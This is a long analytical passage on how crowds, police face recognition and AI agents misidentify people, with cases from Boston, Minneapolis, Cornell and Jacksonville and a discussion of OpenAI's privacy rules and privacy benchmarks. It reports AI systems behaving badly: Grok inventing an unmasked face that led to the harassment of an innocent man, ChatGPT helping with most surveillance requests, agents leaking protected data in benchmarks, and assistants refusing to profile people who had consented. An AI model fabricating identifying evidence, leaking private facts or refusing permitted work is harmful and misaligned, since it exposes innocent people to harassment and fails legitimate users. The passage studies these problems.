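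At 2:43 a.m. a Twitter user announced that the Boston police had identified two suspects, one of them Tripathi. A minute earlier, the same user had praised the internet for caring more about being right than being first, according to International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners*. The user claimed to have heard Tripathi's name on a police scanner. Luther's *#BostonBombing* reports that the journalist Alexis Madrigal, who reconstructed the events, found no recording of the police saying it. The other name, Mike, did come from an officer, who had said "M as in Mike" while spelling out a surname in an unrelated matter, as CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains.

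Within 20 minutes, the number of false tweets rose from 40 in a ten-minute period to 4,690. Those who shared the claim early included a CBS cameraman and a BuzzFeed reporter. Many amateur sleuths told Madrigal that they had heard Tripathi's name on the scanner too. In *When crowdsourcing goes wrong*, Hern (2013) criticised Reddit's hunt within hours but still repeated that the name had come up on the scanner.

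Tripathi's family had set up a Facebook page, hoping he would see it and call home. They took it down when people posted hateful messages on it. His sister missed 58 calls between 3 and 4 a.m., and her mother wanted to answer the phone in case he was calling. He had died on the day he disappeared, a month before the bombing.

NBC's Pete Williams said at 5:16 a.m. that Tripathi was not a suspect, but Philadelphia Magazine's *Times Examines How Reddit Smeared Missing Philly Student as Boston Bomber* notes that the speculation continued. It faded only after the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects, at about 6:40 a.m. Starbird and colleagues counted 22,819 tweets that spread the error and 4,485 that corrected it, or about five to one. That was the lowest ratio among the three false rumours they studied. The ratio was 44 to one for the rumour that a girl had been killed while running the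 race.

### Minneapolis, 2026

On January 7, 2026, an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Nicole Good, 37, in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the officer wore a mask, so the crowd had no face to search for. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the mask from a still image, and it did. The result looked like a photograph, but Grok had invented the lower part of the face. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at UC Berkeley, said in FOX 21's *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* that no technique, AI or otherwise, could accurately reconstruct a half-hidden face.

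By that evening the image was circulating with a name, Steve Grove. Brumfiel could not immediately establish where the name came from (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026). The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta later suggested that someone had probably put the AI-generated face into a reverse image search, which returned the name (Hillis, *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals*, 2026). This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it fits Tuquero's observation that a Missouri gun shop owner called Steven Grove resembles the man in the AI images.

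The shop owner, who had never been to Minnesota, woke the next day to accusations all over his Facebook pages. He and his family received threats, and Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. The crowd also found another Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, and one poster proposed finding his address and "whole history". Some people then accused the newspaper of covering up for its publisher, which gave them a reason to disbelieve its reporting on who the officer was.

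The newspaper called the attacks a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". Under DiResta's explanation, one bad search and a lot of angry people would be enough to cause them without any coordination.

Reporters found the officer's real name within a day from other evidence. The vice president and the homeland security secretary had both said that a car had dragged the same officer in June, and the details matched a federal court filing that named him. This was much better evidence than a face, because the officials and the court had described the incident separately and neither had relied on the picture. The correction did not end the harassment, and calls to boycott the newspaper continued.

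### Cornell, 2026

In September 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe filed a civil lawsuit over an alleged gang rape at Cornell University in 2024. She accused seven members of a fraternity. By mid-October prosecutors had not charged any of them.

This time the crowd started with a set of names and assumed that each belonged to whichever person with that name turned up in a search. *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect* (Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel, 2026) describes threats against an engineering student at the University of Pennsylvania who had never attended Cornell. The Straits Times' *Online 'witch hunt' sweeps up Asians misidentified as Cornell rape accused* (2026) reports similar abuse of an Indonesian man, and of a finance professional whose public LinkedIn profile showed that he had graduated from Cornell four years before the alleged attack.

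Posts on TikTok, Reddit, X and Facebook spread the accusations. One accusation looked official because, according to Wallack and colleagues, the court record mistakenly included the address of a Marine sergeant with the same name as one of the seven men. The sergeant's mother said that strangers threatened the family, called in the middle of the night and threw rubbish into their yard. Some people also blamed the whole fraternity. A lawyer for members who graduated before 2024 said that most of his clients had faced consequences from employers or universities, including being put on leave. The crowd misidentified at least three women as Jane Doe, and armed police went to the real Jane Doe's home after a false report.

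The people wrongly accused did most of the correcting themselves. The Pennsylvania student wrote on his LinkedIn profile that he did not go to Cornell, and others posted videos. The sergeant's family told people they had the wrong man, and people called them liars. A judge sealed several court documents, which kept the wrong address from more readers but did not remove the copies already online.

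Online accusers face little penalty for naming the wrong person. Mike Rothschild, who studies conspiracy theories, slightly overstated this when he told the news agency AFP, in a report published by The Straits Times, that they face "no penalty for being wrong." One of the namesakes hired a lawyer to pursue a woman who had posted his phone number and his parents' address, and some American states ban publishing such details with intent to harass. But there is no comprehensive national law, and suing one person does little about several thousand others.

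### How often a match is right

Haste and anger explain part of these failures, but a calm and careful crowd could make the same mistake. Suppose one person in a pool of 1,000,000 committed a crime, and an investigator has a clue that fits 1 person in 10,000. The culprit fits it, and so do about 100 innocent people. An investigator who stops at the first match is therefore right about 1% of the time.

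The match seems far more convincing than that because the investigator sees how well one person fits and never looks at the other hundred. Ignoring how many others would fit as well is called the base-rate error. Hern wrote that Reddit could not tell a needle from a "needle-like piece of hay."

Now suppose the investigator finds a second, unrelated clue that fits 1 person in 1,000. Of the 100 innocent people who matched the first clue, only 0.1 on average would also fit the second. Across ten such investigations, ten culprits and about one innocent person would fit both clues, so a person who fits both is the culprit about 91% of the time.

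A second clue that comes from the same source as the first adds little. If someone finds a name by searching for a face, we would expect the person with that name to have a similar face. The table assumes that 80 of the 100 innocent people who pass the first test would also pass a second test of this kind.

| Evidence | Innocent people who fit, on average | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|
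| One clue that fits 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| The same clue and a repeat of it from the same source | 80 | 1.2% |
| The same clue and an independent one that fits 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two independent clues, with a 50% chance that the culprit is in the pool | 0.1 | 83% |

The bottom row is there because searchers often forget that the culprit may be missing from their material. In Boston, neither of the men in the FBI's pictures was among the suspects Reddit users had picked out from photographs, so carefully comparing those suspects could never have identified the bombers.

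The evidence against Tripathi was weaker than a single clue in the table. A grainy photograph probably resembles far more than 1 young man in 10,000. His disappearance would count as a second clue only if bombers are more likely than other people to go missing a month before an attack, though it may have felt like one. It also made him easier to find, because his family had been circulating his picture. The supposed scanner report would have been strong independent evidence if it had existed. The many people who repeated it added no evidence, even if they sincerely believed they had heard it.

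If Grok invented the lower half of the face in its picture, the real officer was hardly more likely to match the picture than any other man with similar eyes and build, so a good match was almost no evidence of who fired the gun.

In the Cornell case, one contradiction outweighed two matching facts. The finance professional shared a name and a university with one of the accused, a combination that might fit very few people, but he had left four years too early. Trying to rule him out would mean checking the date, which a person looking for matches can easily skip once the name and university agree.

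A large crowd makes the base-rate problem harder to notice. If 10,000 people each compare 100 faces with a photograph, together they make a million comparisons. Only the few who find a resemblance will post it. Readers see a striking likeness but not the million comparisons that were almost bound to produce one.

Even a 91% chance of being right is a poor standard for accusing people in large numbers. A newspaper that named one person a month on such evidence would name an innocent person about once a year. Ten thousand investigations would name about 900 innocent people. A third independent clue that fits 1 person in 100 would cut that to about ten, so the extra check matters a great deal when someone runs investigations in bulk.

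### Crowds that kept names private

Hern did not object to asking the public for help. For more than a century, wanted posters have shown a suspect's picture to as many people as possible to reach someone who knows him. Viewers don't have to publish their guesses for this to work. A former colleague who recognises a man's face may also know his coat, his tattoo and where he was that week, and can tell the police privately.

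The Sedition Hunters used roughly this method after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They made composite pictures of people in the footage and asked whether anyone knew them. In many posts, they told people to contact the FBI and wrote "DO NOT post names." They referred to suspects by FBI numbers or by nicknames based on appearance, and tracked them in shared spreadsheets. One volunteer built a website that could search the footage for similar faces, but chose not to connect the faces to names because of the risk of misidentification.

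*Sedition Hunters* (Yu, Venkatagiri et al., 2023) analyzed 321,662 tweets by 65,282 users from a year of the community's activity on Twitter. More than 92% of the tweets were retweets. Nearly half of the accounts in the retweet network had shared posts from the main Sedition Hunters account, which never retweeted anyone. Most participants therefore spread requests for help and did little investigating, while a few accounts put the evidence together. Someone at the edge of the network who posted a wild guess could not count on the main account to repeat it.

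Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody monitored whether people obeyed the rule against naming, and that a false claim from one of the leading accounts could have reached most of the community. Koenig noted that some people who investigated the riot did publish personal information. Yu and colleagues credit the community with contributing to numerous arrests and court cases, but they did not count wrong identifications. Their study is good evidence that a large volunteer crowd can work this way for a year, but weaker evidence that the rules kept errors down, particularly since the FBI had much better means of checking a tip than Reddit had in 2013.

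Kurt Luther's research group at Virginia Tech has studied more closely supervised crowds. In October 2019, more than 250 true-crime enthusiasts met in Seattle at a commercial event called CrowdSolve to work on two old cases, a disappearance and a killing. In *CrowdSolve*, Venkatagiri, Gautam and Luther (2021) report observing the event for about 60 hours and interviewing 30 participants.

The organisers controlled both the evidence and the conclusions. Every attendee signed a non-disclosure agreement and received case files on paper. The organisers counted the pages back in at the end of each day. Retired marshals, forensic specialists and other experts taught the attendees, then gave teams of eight to ten specific questions to answer. The results went to the police in a report, with no public list of suspects.

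The detective in charge said some suggestions were new to him. One attendee pointed out that the Canadian police keep a database of car paint, which might identify a vehicle from a flake found in one of the cases. This was a good use of a crowd because one of the 250 people in the room knew something the detective didn't, and he could check it without anyone accusing a suspect.

The rules did not work perfectly. Some attendees visited the place where one victim's body had lain, and one posted photographs of it in the event's private Facebook group. Another attendee worried about people loitering outside the homes of persons of interest. The final report also ranked ideas, including those about possible perpetrators, by how many attendees shared them. Attendees had read the same files and heard the same lectures, so their opinions were not independent, and 100 votes for one suspect might be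 little stronger as evidence than ten.

Supervision also took a lot of work. One organiser spent 350 to 400 hours preparing the files, and the experts struggled to keep up with ten teams at a time. Both cases were still unsolved when the study came out. Its evidence of success is mainly that the participants, the victims' families and the detective found the event worthwhile. The researchers could not give details of the report prepared for the police because they had signed the same agreement as everyone else.

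Luther's group later tried to make such supervision easier to repeat. In *OSINT Research Studios*, Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther (2024) developed a framework in which crowds help professional investigators, and concluded that it supported ethical and effective work in several fields. They evaluated their own design qualitatively, so the study doesn't establish how often such a crowd names the wrong person.

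During the search for the Boston bombers, Reddit users could read at least one similar rule. The photojournalist Marcus DiPaola posted a comment with some basic principles, which listed the names of suspects, victims and bystanders as unethical to share. According to CJR, he did this because the users were committed but had no training in journalism. His comment could not stop anyone from posting, whereas a CrowdSolve attendee who wanted to publish a suspect's file would have had to smuggle out the paper and break a contract.

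### What changes when an agent joins the search

An AI agent could remove some of the causes of these errors. It does not get tired, and it can spend a few more minutes on a check without worrying that somebody else will get the credit. In the Cornell case, it could have searched for everyone with the accused's name, compared their ages and universities, and reported that it could not tell which of the remaining people was the accused. This would have protected the student in Pennsylvania and the man who graduated in 2020, if the user had read and heeded the warning.

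Agents are also good at finding evidence that a crowd overlooks. The reporters in Minneapolis connected two politicians' remarks with an old court filing, and an agent with access to court records could make that kind of connection quickly if it began with the right question. But if a user gave it the invented face and the false name, it might collect a lot of accurate information about the wrong man. The Missouri shop owner had served 23 years in the Army National Guard and sold guns, and a suspicious reader might think both facts supported the accusation, though they would also fit a great many other men.

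Official records would not always help. An agent that gives extra weight to court documents, which is usually sensible, would have accepted the Marine sergeant's address. It could also have found, in a respectable magazine, the claim that Tripathi was named on the scanner.

An agent can make an error more persuasive by the way it presents its results. The Reddit post about Tripathi asked whether he was the second bomber, so readers could see that its author was guessing. A written report with headings and citations can make the same guess look like a finding, much as Grok's clean picture looked like a photograph. Sarah Cammarata, the corporate analyst, told Communications of the ACM that a model's answer can look plausible and still be false, so investigators should check it two or three times against other sources. If a thousand people ask the same model to identify a masked person and all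 get the same name, their answers count as only one source.

Luther expects future investigations to combine experts, crowds and AI, which he compares to the legs of a stool. He thinks crowds contribute scale and local or specialised knowledge. The paint database is an example of specialised knowledge. An agent may well have information about such databases now, but it is less likely to have the local knowledge that a suspect in a photograph has walked with a limp since school. Combining the three is safer than using an agent alone if each contributes its own evidence, but not much safer if the expert and the crowd both start by reading the agent's report.

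The number of investigations will probably matter more than any of this. A crowd needs a shocking event to form, and the publicity also attracts reporters who can find the mistake. An agent needs no such event, so it can look for the person behind a rude review or a minor car accident that no journalist will examine. If agents run 10,000 such searches at the 91% standard, most of the 900 people wrongly named will have to correct the error themselves, if they learn about it.

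AI can also help with corrections, but so far the need for human ratings limits how many are published. X attaches crowd-written fact-checks called Community Notes to misleading posts once enough users with differing views rate them helpful. In September 2026, six AI accounts run by X wrote 55% of the notes that met this standard, according to *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* (DiResta, 2026). In June, the same accounts drafted about 240,000 notes, and users rated about 3,600 of them (1.5%) helpful. Across the programme, 88% of notes are waiting for more ratings. A false accusation that draws national attention may get a note fairly quickly, but one seen only by the accused person's neighbours and employer is unlikely to attract enough raters.

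## Does a human reviewer catch a machine's wrong match?

Most proposals for using AI in investigations have a person check the result before anyone acts on it. Bellingcat requires an employee to verify whatever its researchers get from generative AI, and BBC reporters reviewed the evidence behind Haystack's leads. Police face recognition is the best-documented test of such checks, because many departments have written rules for them, and courts and reporters have examined cases where they failed.

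A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Software compares the face with a large collection of photographs and returns those that resemble it most, sometimes with a similarity score. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, the software returns photographs even if the person in the picture is not in the collection.

Many departments therefore treat a match only as a lead. Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice group, quotes the Orlando police policy, under which a search result is neither a positive identification nor probable cause, the legal basis American police need for an arrest. Officers must act on "the agency's own identity determination". An officer who looks at the two photographs and decides they show the same man arguably meets this requirement without adding any evidence, since the officer and the software both relied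 on the same face.

### Three arrests around Jacksonville

*She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, September 2026) describes the arrest of an innocent 38-year-old father in Jacksonville, Florida, whom it calls Nick. Face recognition pointed to Nick during a police sting against people who solicit children online. According to the article, the lead officer "relied on artificial intelligence to jump to a conclusion" instead of fully investigating. She arrested and interrogated Nick on charges of soliciting a child online and unlawfully using a two-way communication device. An online sting normally leaves other evidence, such as the account and device behind the messages, which she could have used to test the match.

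Payne (2026) reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that Nick lost his freedom and $45,000 because of the arrest, and that a court separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered officials to expunge the case from the record, but at least one police report survived. The officer stayed off the local Brady List, a roster of police whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. A spokesman for the state attorney said officers generally go on it for dishonesty or an arrest, not for mistakes. Webster-Bass accepts that the officer was not dishonest, so the decision is defensible, but it means the list gives officers no reason to check a match more carefully.

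In April 2025, a man bought a car from a stranger in a Jacksonville car park and learned that it was stolen. The sheriff's office ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. That score measures how similar two pictures are on the software's own scale, not the probability that they show the same man. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026) reports that Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

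In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The local police sent a still from the restaurant's camera to neighbouring agencies. The Jacksonville sheriff's office searched a database kept by the Pinellas County sheriff's office and got a photograph of Robert Dillon as a possible match, his lawyer explained in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant, is suing all three agencies. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says that a Jacksonville sergeant was responsible for running or overseeing such searches and for sending the results to other forces. When agencies split the work this way, each can easily assume that another has checked the match.

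The Jacksonville Beach police looked for more evidence by putting Dillon's photograph in a line-up, and at least one witness chose it. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* mentions one restaurant employee, while Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police say two witnesses identified him. The suit alleges that the police did not tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a "regular", which would be odd for a man who lived about five hours away. This is one side's account, but the distance alone should have prompted the police to make a phone call.

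### Why a line-up can repeat the machine's mistake

When face recognition is wrong, it tends to pick somebody who looks like the culprit. If that person is then placed in a line-up with randomly chosen faces, the witness repeats the software's search for the closest resemblance.

Suppose a line-up has six photographs and none shows the culprit. If two witnesses guess at random, each has a one in six chance of choosing the suspect, and both will choose him about 3% of the time. But if a face search selected him because he closely resembles the culprit, each witness might have a 60% chance of choosing him, and both would do so 36% of the time. The 60% is an invented figure and may be too high or too low, but agreement between two witnesses is clearly much weaker evidence after a face search than without one, because it largely reflects the resemblance the software already found.

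The same thing happened to another Florida man, Burgess. Officers used the same search system to find a decades-old mugshot of him and put it in a line-up, and a hotel employee picked him. Prosecutors eventually dropped that case too. An officer in such a case may honestly believe that the department's rule has worked, because the file now contains a match and a witness.

### How many wrongful arrests are there?

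By June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of at least 15 people whom US police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after a false match, including Dillon and Richardson. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave a lower count of at least nine documented cases as of March 2026, most of them involving Black people. One of the nine, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit.

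All these figures are minimums, because police have often not told defendants that face recognition played a part in their arrest, as the AI Incident Database notes in its entry on a Washington Post investigation. The counts also don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many false matches officers rejected. Detroit offers a rough indication. Police there ran 100 searches in 2023, and one led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and spent 11 hours in a cell on suspicion of robbery and carjacking (Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*). One known wrongful arrest per hundred searches is a lot, given that many searches lead to no arrest, though a single case can't establish a rate.

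The Washington Post's investigation, *Arrested by AI* (2025), examined eight of the wrongful arrests and found that police had relied on the match without checking alibis or other evidence. It also found that 15 of the 23 departments whose records it examined had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

The missing checks were mostly simple. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* reports that in a New York case, police wanted an Amazon delivery driver but did not ask Amazon about him. In Detroit, someone could have asked whether the carjacker was heavily pregnant. Neither check requires training in comparing faces, which suggests that there were cheaper remedies than better software or sharper-eyed officers.

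### What experiments found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence counts against it. Researchers can measure it better in experiments, where they know the right answer, than in police cases, where a careless officer might have arrested the wrong man without any software.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system for detecting passport fraud. Participants compared a photograph with a list of similar faces that the software had selected from a large database. They made errors more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, perhaps because officers rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong. Specially trained facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points.

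The order of a list also affects examiners' errors. Dror and colleagues (2012) inserted 3,680 computer-generated lists of fingerprints into the normal casework of 23 examiners and moved the true match up or down. The examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of a list, even when the right print was further down. Because they were experts doing their ordinary job, the result is harder to dismiss than one from students.

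In an experiment by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar pairs of faces were. Some were first shown an earlier decision that the faces belonged to the same person or to different people. Their ratings shifted towards that decision, and it made no difference whether they thought a computer or a human had made it. The problem is therefore partly a bias towards any earlier answer. A supervisor who reads an officer's conclusion before looking at the pictures may be no more independent than the officer.

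In five experiments, Carragher and Hancock (2023) had participants match faces with the help of simulated software that was more than 90% accurate. The help improved their accuracy by 0.73 to 1.46 standard deviations, a large effect, but they consistently did worse than the software alone. They often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that most people judged correctly without help, and they overruled many of its right answers.

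Suppose software judges 1,000 pairs and gets 950 right. A reviewer catches 20 of its 50 mistakes but overturns 60 of its correct answers. The number of correct answers falls to 910, although the reviewer caught 40% of the errors. This review would not be worthwhile at a passport gate with long queues. It could be worthwhile for the police if the reviewer's mistakes mostly meant dropping a correct lead and the 20 catches kept innocent people out of jail. Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of a review meant to prevent false accusations.

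People and software can also do better together than either does alone. Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave 20 deliberately difficult pairs of faces to several groups of people, including 57 forensic face examiners, and to four algorithms. They scored each participant and algorithm by the chance of rating a same-person pair above a different-person pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's, the median score was 1. The test had only 20 pairs, and the examiners had three months and could use their own tools, so a perfect score does not mean the combination would make no mistakes in police work.

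The examiners never saw the algorithm's answers, which is the crucial difference from Carragher and Hancock's design. They made their own judgements, and the researchers combined the two afterwards, so mistakes on one side could cancel out mistakes on the other. The examiners were also much more skilled than ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't prove that independence accounts for the whole gain. Still, independence is the obvious feature to copy, because hiding the machine's answer for a few minutes takes little effort.

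Similar results appear in tasks other than face matching. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This casts doubt on whether human review will remain a safeguard as models improve, unless the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

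### What a useful review needs

Richardson's time cards came from his employer and were independent of the face match, so they would have been just as informative if the software had given him a score of 99%. A reviewer who had the time cards but was bad at comparing faces would have done better than a facial examiner with only the pictures. The lead-only rule works only if it requires officers to look for evidence like this, rather than letting them satisfy it by looking at the face again.

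Detroit has partly addressed this problem. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested, police there may not arrest anyone based on a match alone or on a line-up that directly follows one. This rule is better than Orlando's because an outsider can check whether police followed it from the evidence in the file and the order in which it arrived.

A reviewer also needs to see the alternatives. An officer who receives one photograph can only judge whether it looks like the culprit, and a false match usually does. Seeing several candidates makes it clearer that many people resemble the culprit, but White and colleagues found that people often choose badly from a list, and a ranking can bias them towards the top candidates. A department could reduce the ranking's influence by shuffling the list and removing the scores. It should also let the reviewer answer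 "none of them", and give credit for that answer when it is right.

Extra time is useful only if someone has the job of using it. Phillips and colleagues' examiners had months, which probably helped. But Richardson was in custody for 86 days, and the time cards existed throughout.

The evidence for penalties is weaker, since none of these experiments punished anyone for skipping a check. Officers would probably check more alibis if they faced consequences for not doing so, and American courts may now impose some. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest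 Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage of the case, the judge also denied the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from paying damages. According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a lead-only policy, so the suit may get officers to corroborate matches where the policy did not.

Penalties can also make people use a tool less without making them use it better. Detroit's searches fell from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, and fell again in 2024, as its rules tightened. Fewer searches should mean fewer false matches, but the counts don't measure how carefully officers review the remaining matches.

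### From faces to dossiers

A text dossier is in some ways easier to review than a face match. A face match comes with no evidence beyond the resemblance, but a reviewer can check each claim in a dossier against the page it cites. Most people can do this without special training.

Checking every claim is expensive when a dossier contains many. If there are 200 and each takes three minutes to check, the review takes ten hours and costs $720 at the private investigators' rate, seven times what the dossier cost. Few users will pay that. A reader who skims instead will find most of the dossier accurate and have little reason to stop at a false claim. The experiments on faces didn't test whether a long run of correct answers makes people more trusting, but it probably does.

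Claims that connect a page to a person matter more than others. Paleka and colleagues' agent made a wrong link of this kind when it mistook a cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. A reviewer with one hour should use it to check these links. Ideally, the reviewer would see the two profiles, along with those of a few other people with the same name, before learning which one the agent chose. Otherwise the dossier works like Dillon's line-up, because the agent has selected details that fit and the reader is then impressed by how well they fit.

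Private users will probably check matches less carefully than police do. Officers have training, written policies and supervisors, and a prosecutor has to be willing to take the case, yet some officers still failed to check the suspect's alibi. A private user has none of these safeguards and may want the accusation to be true. Richardson and Osorio could show where they had been because the state had to charge them with something. A landlord who turns down a tenant because of a false match in a dossier doesn't have to give a reason, so the tenant gets no chance to show that the match is wrong.

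## Which of these norms can be built into a model's behaviour?

A landlord who runs a search at home has no supervisor, but the developer of the AI model he uses can decide beforehand what it will look for, withhold or ask. Developers shape this behaviour through training and written instructions. An editor's judgement can't be reduced to a rule, but several of the investigators' norms are specific enough to try building into a model.

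### OpenAI's rules on personal information

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, prohibits a model from giving out private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online." For public figures, the model may provide facts that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm. It should therefore give a user the office number of the mayor of Toronto but not the mayor's personal mobile number. Where possible, the model should cite a source for any personal data it provides.

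This rule resembles the journalists' principle that legal access doesn't justify publication, but OpenAI applies it more strictly. It has the highest level of authority in the document, so neither users nor companies building on the model can switch it off. OpenAI also rules out a "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate. The model is supposed to withhold a private detail from everyone, even where an editor at Bellingcat could decide that the public interest justifies publishing it. The rule leaves some flexibility because whether something counts as private depends partly on context. A model could reasonably treat the ownership record of a minister's undeclared villa as a public matter and still refuse to say where the minister's daughter lives.

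OpenAI also counts a blunt refusal as a mistake in many cases. In one of its examples, a user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for the email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and card details of everyone at a company called Acme. OpenAI treats two responses as wrong: refusing outright, and collecting names from LinkedIn, guessing email addresses and searching the city's property map for homes. The model should decline to provide the private details and suggest another way to approach the company.

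The one exception that matters for dossiers allows a model to translate, summarise, classify or reformat material that the user supplies, on the assumption that the user has a right to it. OpenAI's example is a user who wants to turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The reasoning is that the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds little risk. This holds for a directory, but less so for 300 pages about one woman that a former partner has copied from different websites, because a summary arranged by date and place might show her routine. The model is not allowed to fill in missing private details, and it should refuse if the user reveals an illicit purpose, but a request for a summary might break neither rule.

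OpenAI has since revised the document. The latest version, from October 29, 2026, is organised around five values, including harm minimisation, and changes some default behaviours, according to a release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The 2025 wording is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's general approach than of the exact instructions its models have today. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing such rules gives people something concrete to examine and question. Publication also lets outsiders compare the rules with what the models do, which is useful because OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow them.

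### What models do when someone asks

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* reports one such comparison. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, using the public website without logging in, and read every answer themselves. ChatGPT substantively helped with 33 (60%). It helped with six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks, but only two of the seven about automated systems that would watch people and act on the results with little human review. Some answers ended with a note about ethics, but this protected nobody because the guidance before it was complete.

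The 60% compliance rate applies only to the requests tested. The researchers chose requests to show the range of possible answers, sent each one once without added prompting, and included tasks with ordinary uses. An airport, for example, might legitimately want a face recognition system that works across many cameras. The result still shows that a person could get a good deal of help without disguising the request.

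Lin, Pi and colleagues had almost the opposite experience in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*. They asked commercial assistants, including Claude and ChatGPT Deep Research, to compile profiles of members of the research team, who had agreed to the searches. The assistants often refused, apparently to avoid doxxing, which means publishing someone's identity, address or other personal details without consent and so exposing them to harm. The team then built its own system from language models and search tools, and that system compiled the profiles.

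The two studies may disagree because a request to profile a named person looks like doxxing, while a request to design a monitoring system looks like engineering. If so, the models were more likely to refuse a request to profile one person than a request to help monitor thousands. However, Lin and colleagues did not count refusals, and most of the commercial models in *Profiling for Pennies* complied once they had web search. Refusal seems to depend heavily on the product and the wording, so it is an unreliable barrier against anyone willing to reword the request or switch products.

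### Contextual integrity

Sorting requests into private and public is difficult because the same fact can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. In her 2004 theory of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by whether it follows the norms of the setting it came from. If a patient tells her doctor about a miscarriage, the doctor may tell the nurse who treats her, but it would be wrong to tell the patient's employer.

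The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information is shared. With the birthday photograph, the commander's daughter shows her friends her family at a party. An agent that copies the photograph into a dossier changes the recipient and the terms, and so can violate the family's privacy even though the post was public. The theory also explains what is wrong with compiling a hundred harmless facts, since none of the people who posted them meant to tell a stranger about someone's whole life.

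A setting's norms about sharing information are an incomplete guide to investigating wrongdoing. An official who takes bribes expects his accountant to keep quiet, and a reporter's job is to break that expectation. A model that always followed such norms would protect the official, so it would also need some way to judge the public interest.

Researchers have turned the theory into tests by deciding in advance who may learn each fact. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 5,873 tasks in which an agent handles a user's email, calendar and notes. Every sensitive fact has a hidden list of people who may know it. Nothing is labelled "confidential", so the agent has to work out from the situation what is sensitive. It can complete every task without leaking anything. In one case, a plant sitter needs the door code and the care instructions, but not the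 other private facts in the same accounts.

The six models tested passed between 68.1% and 89.5% of individual steps. The tasks came in sequences of about six, and a single leak failed the whole sequence, so the models completed only 13.0% to 52.9% of sequences without one. If each step had an independent 89.5% chance of being clean, six in a row would be clean about 51% of the time (0.895^6), which is close to the top of that range. A search with 50 steps would be clean about 0.4% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, but a model that usually behaves well can still be almost certain to make a mistake during a long investigation.

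Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in a benchmark called AgentCIScope. For each of 936 tasks, they wrote a "contract" that lists the participants, the facts an agent may use, the facts it must protect and the people who must not receive them. To avoid arbitrary choices, they had a language model judge each protected fact from the viewpoints of someone very concerned about privacy, someone moderately concerned and someone unconcerned. They kept a fact on the protected list only if its disclosure was objectionable from all three viewpoints. They also checked each contract against a privacy law or policy.

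Twelve agents leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of the tasks. Running each task five times raised the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points. The same model's rate could also differ by more than ten points depending on the software that ran it, so a developer can't fully determine an agent's behaviour through training alone.

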